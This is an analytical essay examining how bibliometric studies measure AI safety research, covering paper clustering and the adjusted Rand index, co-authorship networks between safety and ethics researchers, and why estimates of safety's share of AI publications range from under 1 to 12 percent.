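Comparing two groupings of the same papers is awkward because cluster numbers have no fixed meaning. Cluster 3 in one grouping might correspond to cluster 1 in the other, or to parts of several clusters. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of papers. For each pair, it checks whether each grouping puts the two papers together, and it corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does:

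adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both − expected) / (average of the two groupings' pairs together − expected)

The expected number is the number of pairs together in one grouping times the number together in the other, divided by the number of possible pairs. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

Suppose experts divide eight papers into four on adversarial examples and four on interpretability. An algorithm puts one interpretability paper in with the adversarial ones, giving groups of five and three. Eight papers make 28 pairs. The experts put 12 pairs together, the algorithm puts 13 together, and 9 pairs are together in both. The number expected by chance is 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.6, and the average of 12 and 13 is 12.5. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (9 − 5.6) / (12.5 − 5.6), or 0.49. One misplaced paper lowers the index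 from 1 to 0.49, partly because the collection is so small.

Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, clustered 692 papers about bias in AI systems, a subject that ETO's definition of safety partly covers. They first assigned each paper by hand to one of five domains: general fairness (319), language models (151), health (115), recommender systems (69) and graph-based methods (38), which use networks of relationships between people or items. They then embedded the abstracts, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and ran HDBSCAN, which found four clusters and left eight papers ungrouped. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the domains was 0.53.

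Having four clusters instead of five explains little of the gap between 0.53 and 1. If the algorithm had merged the graph papers into general fairness and grouped every other paper correctly, the index would have been 0.88. In the health domain, 87 percent of papers were in a single cluster, as were 86 percent in the recommender domain. Most papers on language models were spread over two clusters, and general fairness had papers in all four.

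Shrestha and colleagues used the five hand-made domains to choose the map they clustered, although they say they didn't use the domains at any stage of the clustering. They tried three embedding models with 20 combinations of UMAP settings each, and chose the version that best separated the domains. This made the clusters more likely to match the domains than clusters from an arbitrary map would have been.

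They also repeated the analysis with UMAP's default settings, which gave three clusters and an index of 0.36. They say this confirms that their domains don't depend on the tuning, because four domains each still had 81 to 90 percent of their papers in a single cluster. But with only three clusters, at least two of those four domains must have shared one. If general fairness and language models, the two largest domains, shared a cluster with the graph papers, the index could not have exceeded 0.48 even with no other mistakes. The result supports the more modest claim that papers on health and on recommender systems use distinctive language, but it doesn't show a boundary between general fairness and language models in the data.

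The index can't show which grouping is better, either. The hand-made domains also depend on judgement, and people's judgements differ, as ETO's double-labelled articles showed. In a trial of 50 papers, Dönmez and Falenska's annotators had an average kappa of 0.55 on whether a paper was about alignment at all. This rose to 0.80 in a second trial, after they discussed their disagreements.

### Seeds, neighbours and flat maps

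Several of these methods involve chance. K-means usually starts from random centres, and UMAP uses random numbers to arrange the papers. Researchers often fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices, so that a rerun gives the same result, as Dönmez and Falenska did for their ten topics. This doesn't show whether another seed would have given a similar result. In their case it probably would have, because they used a version of NMF that calculates its starting point from the data.

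A better test is to run the whole procedure with, say, 20 different seeds and calculate the adjusted Rand index between every pair of runs. An average of 0.9 would mean the clusters are stable. If the average were 0.5, the runs would agree with each other no better than Shrestha and colleagues' clusters agreed with their domains, and interpreting a single run in detail would be of little use.

The number of neighbours in UMAP can matter as much as the seed. *Researching Alignment Research* reports that its map was unstable when this number was small. Dönmez and Falenska used two neighbours for their BERTopic filter, far below the default of 15, so the groups they discarded might have been quite different in another run.

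In two dimensions, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other. A flat map of five equally different research topics therefore has to place some pairs closer than others, and readers will tend to assume the close pairs are related. This makes the gaps between clusters on a UMAP plot poor evidence of how much two fields have in common.

This distortion does less harm if the map is only an illustration. A member of Kirchner's team told a reader that they had clustered in all 768 dimensions and drawn the map separately. The plot supports this, because its clusters overlap slightly, which k-means clusters computed in two dimensions can't do. Shrestha and colleagues clustered the flat map itself. They argue that distances mean little in very high dimensions, because all points tend to become about equally far apart. That is a real problem, but solving it doesn't require going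 all the way down to two dimensions. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compressed 36,113 ICLR submissions to 50 dimensions before clustering them.

| Study | Papers | Dimensions when clustering | Groups | Papers left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and arXiv papers | 768 | 5 (chosen) | None |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 692 | 2 | 4 | 1% |
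| Dönmez and Falenska, filter | 1,089 | 2 | 20 (chosen) | 26% |
| Huang | 36,113 | 50 | 113 | 34% |

Dönmez and Falenska cautiously kept their ungrouped papers for the annotators to read. In Huang's study, HDBSCAN couldn't place a third of the papers in any topic. Each topic's share of the conference is a percentage of all papers, including the unplaced ones, but the topic's own count leaves them out. Huang also set the minimum cluster size to 50, as CSET did, which is too high for a subject as small as control.

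A minimum cluster size can also affect how people interpret a small field. Shrestha and colleagues found graph-based papers scattered over all four clusters (18, 12, 7 and 1) and concluded that they share a method but aren't a research area of their own. That may be true, but the minimum cluster size was 20, so the 38 graph papers could have formed their own cluster only if more than half of them were packed closely together.

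### Names that people add afterwards

These algorithms don't give clusters names like "value alignment". Kirchner and colleagues chose the names by skimming articles from each cluster and considering what its most prolific authors usually work on. They present the names as descriptive, unlike the categories that experts propose, and call their approach comparatively unbiased. That may be true of the grouping, but the names depend on what the team already knew about the authors. An appendix to the manuscript gives the same five clusters different names.

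A cluster's name can also fit only some of its papers. Dönmez and Falenska used the most typical words of their largest topic to label it "Bias, veracity, and stereotyping effects". When they combined the topics into themes, all 45 papers in this topic went under "bias and fairness assessment", although the annotators had given only 19 papers in the whole collection the label for bias and fairness. The topic also includes a paper on personalised evaluation of open-ended text, which seems to fit better under personalisation.

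Language models can write the names instead, as they do for ETO's and OpenAlex's clusters. They are faster and more consistent than people, but a mixed cluster is still hard to name because a short name has to leave something out. One way to test any name is to give it to a new reader with a shuffled set of papers from inside and outside the cluster. If the reader can't tell which papers belong, the name doesn't describe the cluster.

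Another option is to choose the topic names in advance. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics across 80,814 papers from five AI conferences by matching keywords to a set vocabulary instead of using LDA. When they compared conferences, for example, they counted "LLM" and "large language models" as one topic. They acknowledge that LDA finds themes nobody thought to list, but a fixed vocabulary gives labels that are easy to interpret and mean the same thing at every conference. A fixed vocabulary for safety research would go out of date, as the Zagreb keyword list did.

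### Clusters as a starting point

Like CSET's map, text clusters are more useful as a guide to what to read than as evidence about a field. Kirchner and colleagues offered their clusters as a baseline to compare with experts' overviews of the field, and suggested that the differences could show funders which areas are neglected. Dönmez and Falenska similarly used mismatches between topics and hand labels to help them decide what to read closely. These mismatches often revealed papers that used a word like "values" in different senses or left out a key term.

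The claim that alignment foundations research is isolated from the rest of the field goes further, because there the clusters themselves are the evidence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, went furthest in separating exploration from evidence. They ran BERTopic on 3,555 papers about AI safety and AI ethics, but only to explore the collection before writing their own categories. For safety papers, they defined 56 specific kinds of risk, such as jailbreaking and sycophancy (a system telling users what they want to hear), and 70 kinds of mitigation. One of them then labelled every paper by hand from its title and abstract, with up to three categories each. A paper on moral arguments as jailbreaks could therefore count under both subjects, which isn't possible with methods that assign each paper one topic.

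## Author networks and the line between safety and ethics

Clusters of papers can show which topics have similar vocabularies, but not which researchers work together. Co-authorship networks can show this by linking people who have written papers together. Researchers have used them to study what connects people in AI safety and how separate the field is from AI ethics, which studies unfairness, lack of accountability and other harms that AI systems already cause.

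Roytburg and Miller describe two long-running complaints. Some ethics researchers think that safety's focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers find ethics recommendations hard to turn into changes to a model.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of safety and ethics papers. They counted all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences as ethics, and 1,780 papers from their earlier review and from safety labs and researchers as safety. They found that both sets cover explanation, benchmarks, governance and misuse. The wording of the two sets has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. They deliberately left open whether the two communities are separate, a question they said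 would take sociological or anthropological research to answer.

### Links, steps and homophily

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman linked two scientists if they had written at least one paper together. The path length between two people is the number of links in the shortest chain that joins them. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben with Chen, but Ana and Chen have never written together, the path length between Ana and Chen is two. Reachability is the fraction of pairs joined by a chain of a given length or shorter.

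Homophily is the tendency of people to link with others in the same group. Researchers usually measure it as the fraction of links that join two people with the same label. This fraction is informative only when compared with what random mixing would produce, which is one half for two groups of the same size with equally many links. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) makes this comparison for computer scientists and finds strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers.

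### How Roytburg and Miller labelled people

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, safety or trustworthy AI. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

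They tested the keywords on 225 papers. The keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41 and 56 percent, so they added the language model. The safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the true recall is probably lower. In a test on 120 papers, the language model agreed with one annotator on 109 and with the other on 113. The annotators agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5 percent, which the paper mislabels as a Cohen's kappa.

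The language model also labeled each paper as safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller based their labels on keywords instead. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety keywords. Papers scoring 1 were classed as pure safety (2,874 papers), those scoring 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so the label of a paper on explaining loan decisions could depend on which word its abstract uses. A FAccT paper on jailbreaking would count as ethics for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, but "jailbreaking" is one of Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords.

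They then scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and dropped authors with only one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51 percent, were mixed. If each author's papers had been random draws from the collection, about 59 percent of authors with two papers would have been mixed, and a higher share of those with three or more. So researchers do specialise, but about half of those with at least two papers have worked on both subjects.

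### What the 83 percent covers

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is a homophily of 83.1 percent. Separately, safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their links within their own group, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent.

These three figures are consistent only if the network has two groups, with no third group of mixed authors. If 100 links join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, the 73.5 percent figure implies about 277 links within safety, and the 68.2 percent figure implies about 214 within ethics. Then 491 of the 591 links are within a group, which matches the third figure, 83.1 percent.

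But under the published definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. If the calculation had included only pure authors, homophily would have been 100 percent. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side or the other, by a rule they don't explain, so their description of the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" can't be right.

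If links formed at random, about 49 percent would run between the two groups. The actual share is 17 percent, about a third of that, which is a substantial separation.

Co-authors tend to get the same label partly because the method counts a shared paper's keywords towards both of their labels. Suppose that every author writes three papers, that a coin flip decides whether each paper is safety or ethics, and that an author's label follows the majority. Nobody specialises, but two people who share one paper get the same label 62.5 percent of the time, and two people who share two papers get the same label 75 percent of the time.

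Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors and, separately, by randomly rewiring the links. Both checks gave significantly lower homophily. But both break the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so they can't detect this effect. A better check would shuffle the labels among papers, keep each paper's authors the same, and recalculate each author's label. The observed 83.1 percent is higher than either figure in the example, so specialisation probably explains part of it, though the published results don't show how much.

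### Authors who bridge the two sides

Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1 percent of authors with the most links (about 46 people) were on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 percent were on 88.1 percent. They conclude that contact between the two sides depends on a few central people.

Contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a small share of authors, but so would contact between almost any two groups in this network. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the top 1 percent of authors were still on 52.9 percent of the paths between the two random groups, and the top 5 percent were on 86.4 percent. The line between safety and ethics therefore accounts for only a few percentage points of the top authors' share. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reports that Newman had already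 found something similar in other sciences, where most scientists' paths to other scientists go through just one or two of their collaborators.

Their evidence that the connection is fragile has the same weakness. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both random versions, probably because those 100 authors included the whole top 1 percent. Homophily did rise as they removed more authors, reaching 90.7 percent after 400, which suggests that well-connected authors are more likely than others to work across the line between safety and ethics.

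### Who can reach whom

The reachability table gives the best evidence on whether safety and ethics are separate fields. It shows the percentage of author pairs that a chain of three, five or seven links can connect.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each | Gap between "one of each" and the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.4 points (p < 0.05) |
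| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 2.4 points (p < 0.01) |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 1.0 point (not significant) |

If safety and ethics were separate fields, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher should be less likely to be connected than two researchers from the same field. This holds for both fields only at three steps. At five steps, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected (16.9 percent) than two ethics researchers (15.0 percent). Safety researchers are so well connected to each other that they raise the average, which produces the gap in the last column.

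The gap also shrinks with distance. Pairs of authors from opposite sides are 44 percent less likely than the average pair to be within three steps, 12 percent less likely to be within five and 3 percent less likely to be within seven. This fits a single loose network with a denser safety part better than two separate fields. People mostly write with others on their own side, but the line between safety and ethics makes little difference beyond their close colleagues.

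The figure for ethics may be low because the label is broad. Its keywords include hate speech, copyright, facial recognition and job automation, and people who study such different subjects have little reason to write papers together.

Roytburg and Miller emphasise a different comparison. They found 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, and report that a randomly labelled network would have 21.5 percent. By that standard, ethics researchers are even more cut off from each other. The 21.5 percent also looks too high, probably because their shuffle gave labels to mixed authors too, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links. Shuffling the labels among only the 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors should give the average for all their pairs, about 18.6 percent. Measured against that figure, the shortfall is 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

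These distances also depend on which papers are in the network. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) describes two people in a university department who seem unconnected because the study left out a colleague elsewhere who works with both. Kossinets's *Effects of missing data in social networks* tested this on a network of scientific collaborations and found that such omissions can "dramatically alter" its statistics. Roytburg and Miller's paths run only through the 6,442 papers they selected, so two researchers who co-wrote a paper on image recognition can appear unconnected. Calculating the same distances through all 102,329 papers they collected would show how much this matters.

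### Two hundred papers chosen by hand

*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by Anna Thieser and other social science PhD students, looks only at the safety side. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. To represent what people in the field regard as its canon, the team started with landmark papers, then followed X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They checked their list against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook's references.

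More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network. To find the people who connect it, the team measured betweenness, or how often a person is on the shortest paths between others. Authors with more than one affiliation across the 200 papers make up less than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had moved between academia and industry in mid-career. Among institutions, elite universities were the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but were much less central, which the team takes as a sign that they are insular. The team describes AI safety as a "trading zone" in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

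The result for people with several affiliations partly reflects how many papers they have in the collection. Someone with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because all their co-authors are already linked to one another. Only people with at least two papers can score higher, and a change of affiliation would also show up mainly among them. A fairer test would compare people who changed affiliation with people who didn't but have the same number of papers in the collection.

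The choice of papers can change the rankings just as much. Suppose a researcher wrote two papers, each with three different co-authors who have no other links. The researcher is on the only path between nine pairs of people if the collection includes both papers, but has a betweenness of zero if it includes only one. Searching for papers by prominent researchers makes it more likely that the collection has several papers by each of them, so they tend to rank as central. It also makes a single connected network more likely, because each paper found this way shares an author with the ones that led to the search.

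Commenters on the post raised a similar problem. One pointed out that MATS alone lists about 185 papers, and that adding similar organisations' lists would bring the total to roughly 400 to 500, many not among the original 200. Thieser's team replied that universities might look central partly because fellows at such programmes give their graduate school as their affiliation. If so, a larger collection would not fix the problem unless the team also recorded the fellowships.

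Thieser acknowledged that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and said this was why the team had asked for feedback. The team had considered choosing papers by fixed criteria but worried that keywords would distort a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. The keyword studies differ enough to make this concern reasonable. The team plans to compare its results with a larger, less selective collection. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract apparently from the same project for a sociology conference in August 2026, still describes the collection as purposive.

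### Groups decided before the network

In both studies, people defined the groups before anyone drew a network. Thieser's team decided which papers were safety research, and Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort papers into safety and ethics. A network built this way can test whether a given division separates people, but it can't show that the division is the most important one, or that the field has two parts instead of five.

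Running a clustering algorithm such as Leiden on the authors, without using any labels, could test whether safety and ethics are separate communities. Two large groups that matched safety and ethics would be much stronger evidence that they are. If the authors grouped by country, employer or conference instead, the safety–ethics line would be one of several, and perhaps a minor one. A simpler check would be to calculate homophily for those other labels. Language processing researchers probably also write mostly with each other, so 83.1 percent might turn out to be ordinary.

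Co-authorship also leaves out other kinds of contact. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that researchers can influence each other without writing together, and they measure collaboration because citations are harder to interpret. They also conclude that the barriers between the two sides are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the topics overlap, but the network can't establish this. Someone who studies bias in hiring software and someone who studies reward hacking may never write together because they dislike each other's politics, work in different departments, or have no question in common. All three reasons would leave the same gap in the network, and interviews with the researchers would distinguish them better.

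## Why published shares of safety research differ

Published estimates of safety's share of AI research run from under 1 percent to about 12 percent. The highest comes from *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which argues that safety researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills as harms of AI assistants. To find out what safety research covers instead, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They counted about 9 percent of the papers as safety research in 2022 and 12 percent in 2025.

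Every share in the table is one count divided by another, and the studies differ on both counts.

| Source | Safety share | What counts as safety | Corpus and years | Safety papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, 2022 | 0.8%, reported as under 1% | Any paper in eight clusters mostly about robustness, interpretability or reward learning | CSET's map of science, all years to about 2021 | 15,197 | Over 1.9 million |
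| ETO, 2024 | 2% | A broad definition, applied by a trained classifier | Merged Academic Corpus, 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 1.2 million |
| ETO, 2025 | 2% | The same | Merged Academic Corpus, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Not given |
| Three-conference count, all years | 4.2% | Frontier safety and misalignment, as judged by a language model | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 55,794 |
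| Three-conference count, latest year | 8.3% | The same | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 999 | 11,979 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 12% | Keywords for a wide range of harms | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL conferences, 2025 | Over 2,000 | About 18,000 |

### Pooled years and single years

In 2019–2024, the years both sources cover, ETO's share of safety papers is higher than the conference share, as its broader definition would lead one to expect. The conference count for those years has 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9 percent, while ETO's data imply about 3 percent. For 2022 alone, the conference share was 1.0 percent, and ETO's was about 3.2 percent if its counts grew steadily. The overall conference figure of 4.2 percent is about twice ETO's 2 percent, but three-quarters of the safety papers behind it come from 2025 and 2026, which ETO's figures don't cover.

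When a share is rising quickly, an average over several years describes few of those years well. The conference share was never above 1.5 percent before 2024 and has been above 6 percent since 2025. The right figure is 8.3 percent for what conferences accept now and 4.2 percent for everything they have accepted since 2019.

The safety share for a single recent year is less reliable in ETO's data than in conference data. ETO warns that its corpus may be materially incomplete for the most recent two years, because publishers' records take time to arrive. This wouldn't affect the share if the missing papers were a random sample, but they may not be. arXiv supplies its papers directly, and many safety researchers post there, while an article applying AI to crop yields may not appear until the journal's records arrive. The safety share for the newest years could therefore be too high until the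 other articles are added.

### Breadth of definition

The best evidence on breadth comes from studies of nearly the same conferences. In 2022, Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 9 percent where the three-conference count found 1.0 percent. For 2023, the three-conference count gives 1.5 percent, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, puts the "safety-relevant" share of papers at top machine learning venues at about 2 percent. Only the 9 percent figure includes the ACL conferences, but they can't explain most of the ninefold gap.

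The keywords behind the 9 percent cover toxicity, fairness, violence, cybersecurity, misinformation, mental health and more, along with general words such as "safe", "harm" and "risk". The three-conference count puts much of this work in its classes for ethics and reliability. Chalkidis and Søgaard's published list also includes some very common words, such as "representation" and "explicit". A search for "representation" would match a large part of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. They say they searched the proceedings with more specific terms, such as "child abuse" instead of "child", because they couldn't check thousands of papers by hand. They don't list those terms, and they ask readers to rely on the trends, not the exact numbers.

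Even a broad keyword list can miss papers. A search using one such list found that about 15 percent of FAccT papers concerned AI safety. Stanford's AI Index, using its own keywords, counted 67 percent of FAccT's 2025 papers as responsible AI.

Changes in the shares may be more informative than their levels. Between 2022 and 2025 the broad share rose by about a third, from 9 to 12 percent, while the three-conference share rose sixfold, from 1.0 to 6.1 percent. One explanation is that concern about harm in general grew slowly while researchers moved from older subjects, such as fairness in classifiers, to the safety of language models. Another is that unrelated papers matching the keywords make up a fixed fraction of all papers each year, which would hide some of the growth. If that fraction were 6 percent, the real share would have doubled from 3 to 6 percent. Someone would have to read a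 sample of the matches to tell these explanations apart.

### All literature and selective venues

ETO counts articles from journals, preprint servers and conferences of every kind. Its reported growth rate implies about 290,000 AI articles in 2022. The three conferences accepted 4,998 papers that year, less than 2 percent of that number.

Much of the larger AI literature applies existing methods to practical problems. Articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10 percent of ETO's AI total. A paper on reading chest X-rays counts toward that total but usually falls outside ETO's definition of safety, so it lowers the safety share. Medicine alone doesn't lower the share much, though. Removing every medical article would raise the 2019–2024 share from about 3.0 to 3.4 percent, even if none were about safety.

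Selective conferences probably devote a larger share of their papers to safety research. In 2022 ETO's share was about 3 percent, while the broad keyword search found 9 percent at the leading conferences. Both used wide definitions, but ETO used a trained classifier instead of a keyword list, which must explain some of the gap. The effect of the venues alone is therefore smaller than threefold.

### Thresholds

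A share also depends on how much of a paper or cluster must be about safety for it to count. Toner and Acharya used a threshold of 40 percent and found a share of 0.8 percent. With the 10 percent threshold of ETO's public map, and with the cluster on AI futures included, they would have found 1.0 percent.

The threshold for counting a paper as safety research matters more. In Silva's study of ten conferences, the safety share fell from 4.6 to 3.1 percent after the model removed papers that mentioned safety only in passing.

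The loosest rule counts any paper that uses a relevant word. By that rule, 14 percent of AI papers would count as safety research with Toney and Probasco's 13 terms, while their 18 clusters held only 2 to 3 percent.

### What counts as an AI paper

All the estimates that cover the whole literature depend on a model trained on arXiv's subject tags to identify AI papers, but CSET and ETO have used such models in different ways.

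In 2021, CSET labelled papers with a model that James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick had described in 2020. The model was trained on arXiv papers, which counted as AI if they had at least one of four labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, multi-agent systems and statistical machine learning. It gave separate labels for computer vision, language processing and robotics. It covered English papers from 2010 onwards, and CSET found Chinese-language AI papers by matching text patterns.

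Toner and Acharya counted every paper in the clusters that were more than half AI, rather than only the papers with an AI label. If a cluster of 1,000 papers on industrial control has 510 AI papers, all 1,000 go into the denominator, including the 490 that aren't about AI. If a cluster of 1,000 papers on medical scans has 490 AI papers, none of them count. The first error raises the denominator and the second lowers it, so they may partly cancel out.

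ETO now counts individual articles. According to its documentation, it adds the AI tag to any article that its models label as computer vision, language processing or robotics, even if its AI model did not label the article as AI. For 2017–2022, ETO counted about 400,000 articles on vision, 185,000 on robotics and 135,000 on language processing, out of 1.2 million.

If ETO left out all robotics articles, the total would fall to about 1 million and the safety share would rise from 2.5 to at most 3.0 percent. The rise would be smaller because some safety articles are also about robots. ETO applies its safety classifier only to articles with the AI tag, so a wider definition of AI can add to the safety count as well as the total.

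The table shows how far the total moves. The rows marked "arithmetic" come from dividing a published count by a published percentage.

| What counts as an AI paper | Years | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper in a cluster that is more than half AI | All years to about 2021 | Over 1.9 million | Reported |
| Any paper that CSET's model labelled as AI | 2010–2021 | About 2.3 million | Arithmetic: 322,209 papers are 14% |
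| ETO's AI tag | 2017–2022 | About 1.2 million | Reported |
| ETO's AI tag | 2017–2022 | 1.5 million | Arithmetic: 30,000 papers are 2% |
| ETO's AI tag | 2018–2023 | 2.25 million | Arithmetic: 45,000 papers are 2% |
| ETO's AI tag | 2019–2024 | About 2 million | Arithmetic: nearly 200,000 papers are roughly 10% |

The totals of 1.2 and 1.5 million describe the same articles. A share reported as 2 percent could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so 30,000 safety articles could come from a total of 1.2 to 2 million. Calculating the total from a rounded share therefore adds an uncertainty larger than most of the differences between definitions of AI. The estimate from clusters is less sensitive to the total, since dividing its 15,197 papers by 2.3 million instead of 1.9 million lowers the share from 0.8 to 0.7 percent.

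Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* counts an article as AI only if its primary topic belongs to OpenAlex's subfield for artificial intelligence. OpenAlex has a separate subfield for computer vision, so this definition would exclude most of the vision articles in ETO's total. Without its 400,000 vision articles, ETO's total for 2017–2022 would be 800,000, and the safety share could be as high as 3.8 percent. The real share would be lower, since many papers on adversarial examples are about images and would be excluded too.

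Our World in Data publishes counts of AI articles by country, but it takes them from ETO's Country Activity Tracker, which uses the same corpus. The two sources therefore share a definition of AI, and matching totals would not be evidence that ETO classified the right papers as AI. Checking that would require a different method of finding AI papers.

### How the share can stay at 2 percent while safety research grows by 312 percent

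ETO reported that safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. It explained that AI research as a whole was growing too. This is only part of the explanation, because AI research would also have had to grow by 312 percent to account for all of it. AI research grew by 121 percent between 2017 and 2022, the period for which ETO published growth rates for both.

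Like the 2017–2022 figures, the 2 percent is also an average over six years in which the share was rising. Suppose that safety started at 1.4 percent of AI research in 2018 and grew by 312 percent, while AI research again grew by 121 percent. By 2023 safety would make up 1.4 × 4.12 / 2.21 = 2.6 percent, almost double its 2018 share. If both grew steadily in between, the six-year average would be 2.1 percent, which rounds to the published 2 percent.

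Comparing the two reports doesn't reveal the rise either, because their periods have five years in common. Replacing 2017 with 2023 changes the average much less than the yearly share changed, and rounding can hide the remaining difference. A yearly series would show the rise.

### From estimate to headline

According to ETO's first figures, which Semafor reported in April 2024, safety accounted for 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. The share for China was 1 percent. Both are consistent with 2 percent worldwide, because American authors are on 40 percent of safety articles but only 18 percent of AI articles. The calculation below uses ETO's rounded figures for 2017–2022.

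| Authors | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one American | 40% of 30,000 = 12,000 | 18% of 1.2 million = 216,000 | 5.6% |
| At least one Chinese | 12% of 30,000 = 3,600 | 25% of 1.2 million = 300,000 | 1.2% |
| All others | 14,400 | 684,000 | 2.1% |

The last row includes articles with no known country and does not adjust for the overlap between American and Chinese articles. Semafor's 5 percent is slightly lower than 5.6 percent, probably because it stops at 2021 and leaves out the year with the highest safety share. Missing affiliations matter less here than in a ranking of countries, since they remove American articles from both counts.

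A low national share doesn't show that a country's researchers care less about safety. ETO found that Chinese researchers focus more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision, and publishing more applied vision papers lowers a country's safety share even if it publishes just as much safety research.

Semafor also reported that ETO's parent, CSET, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in AI safety. A broad definition of safety raises the share, so ETO's choice of definition doesn't support the suspicion that the research was meant to make safety look neglected.

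DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* was less careful, and its headline stated an estimate as fact. It also noted that no organisation had produced more than 2 percent of safety publications and took this as a sign that a larger effort was needed. But that figure only shows that the work is spread over many organisations, and it would be just as low in a field ten times the size with the same spread.

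The figure reached influential readers through *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper states that "Only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety", citing Toner and Acharya's brief and ETO's Almanac page as it stood in February 2024. Acharya co-authored both the brief and the *Science* paper. Neither source gives a range of 1 to 3 percent. The range seems to be a margin around ETO's 2 percent, with a lower end that matches the brief's "less than 1 percent".

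The range is a fair summary of what people knew in early 2024, but it combines two definitions. The brief covers three technical subjects, while ETO also counts work on bias and some kinds of governance. ETO's definition is closer to the paper's own research agenda, which includes reducing bias and serving diverse populations. The range would be a poor description of leading conferences in 2026.

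### Whether a low share means neglect

Bengio and colleagues use the 3 percent figure to argue that humanity invests far too little in safety, and they call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Because the figure is a share of papers, not of spending, the gap between 3 percent and a third doesn't measure how much spending would have to rise. They base their case mainly on the size of the risks and the difficulty of the technical problems, so it would still hold with a different paper count.

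People who infer neglect from a low share may be making either of two arguments. One is that safety research has to keep pace with research that makes AI more capable. This depends on the ratio, so a fourfold increase in safety papers doesn't help if other research grows as fast. The other is that an extra researcher achieves more when few people work in the field. This depends on the absolute amount of safety research, and 45,000 articles in six years took many people to produce, even if they are only 2 percent of the total.

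A comparison of safety research with capabilities research should count only the papers that advance capabilities, not every paper outside safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that most of the 98 percent of papers at top venues that aren't about safety focus on building more powerful systems more quickly. But many of those papers are about theory, applications or fairness, and do little or nothing to speed up the most capable systems. It also cautions that the proportion of researchers working on safety doesn't by itself make AI safe.

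Research on large language models may be a better comparison for people worried about frontier systems. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on these models from 2019 to 2024. If a quarter of the roughly 56,000 safety articles from those years were about language models, they would make up about 11 percent of language-model research. ETO hasn't published the overlap, so the real share could be well above or below this.

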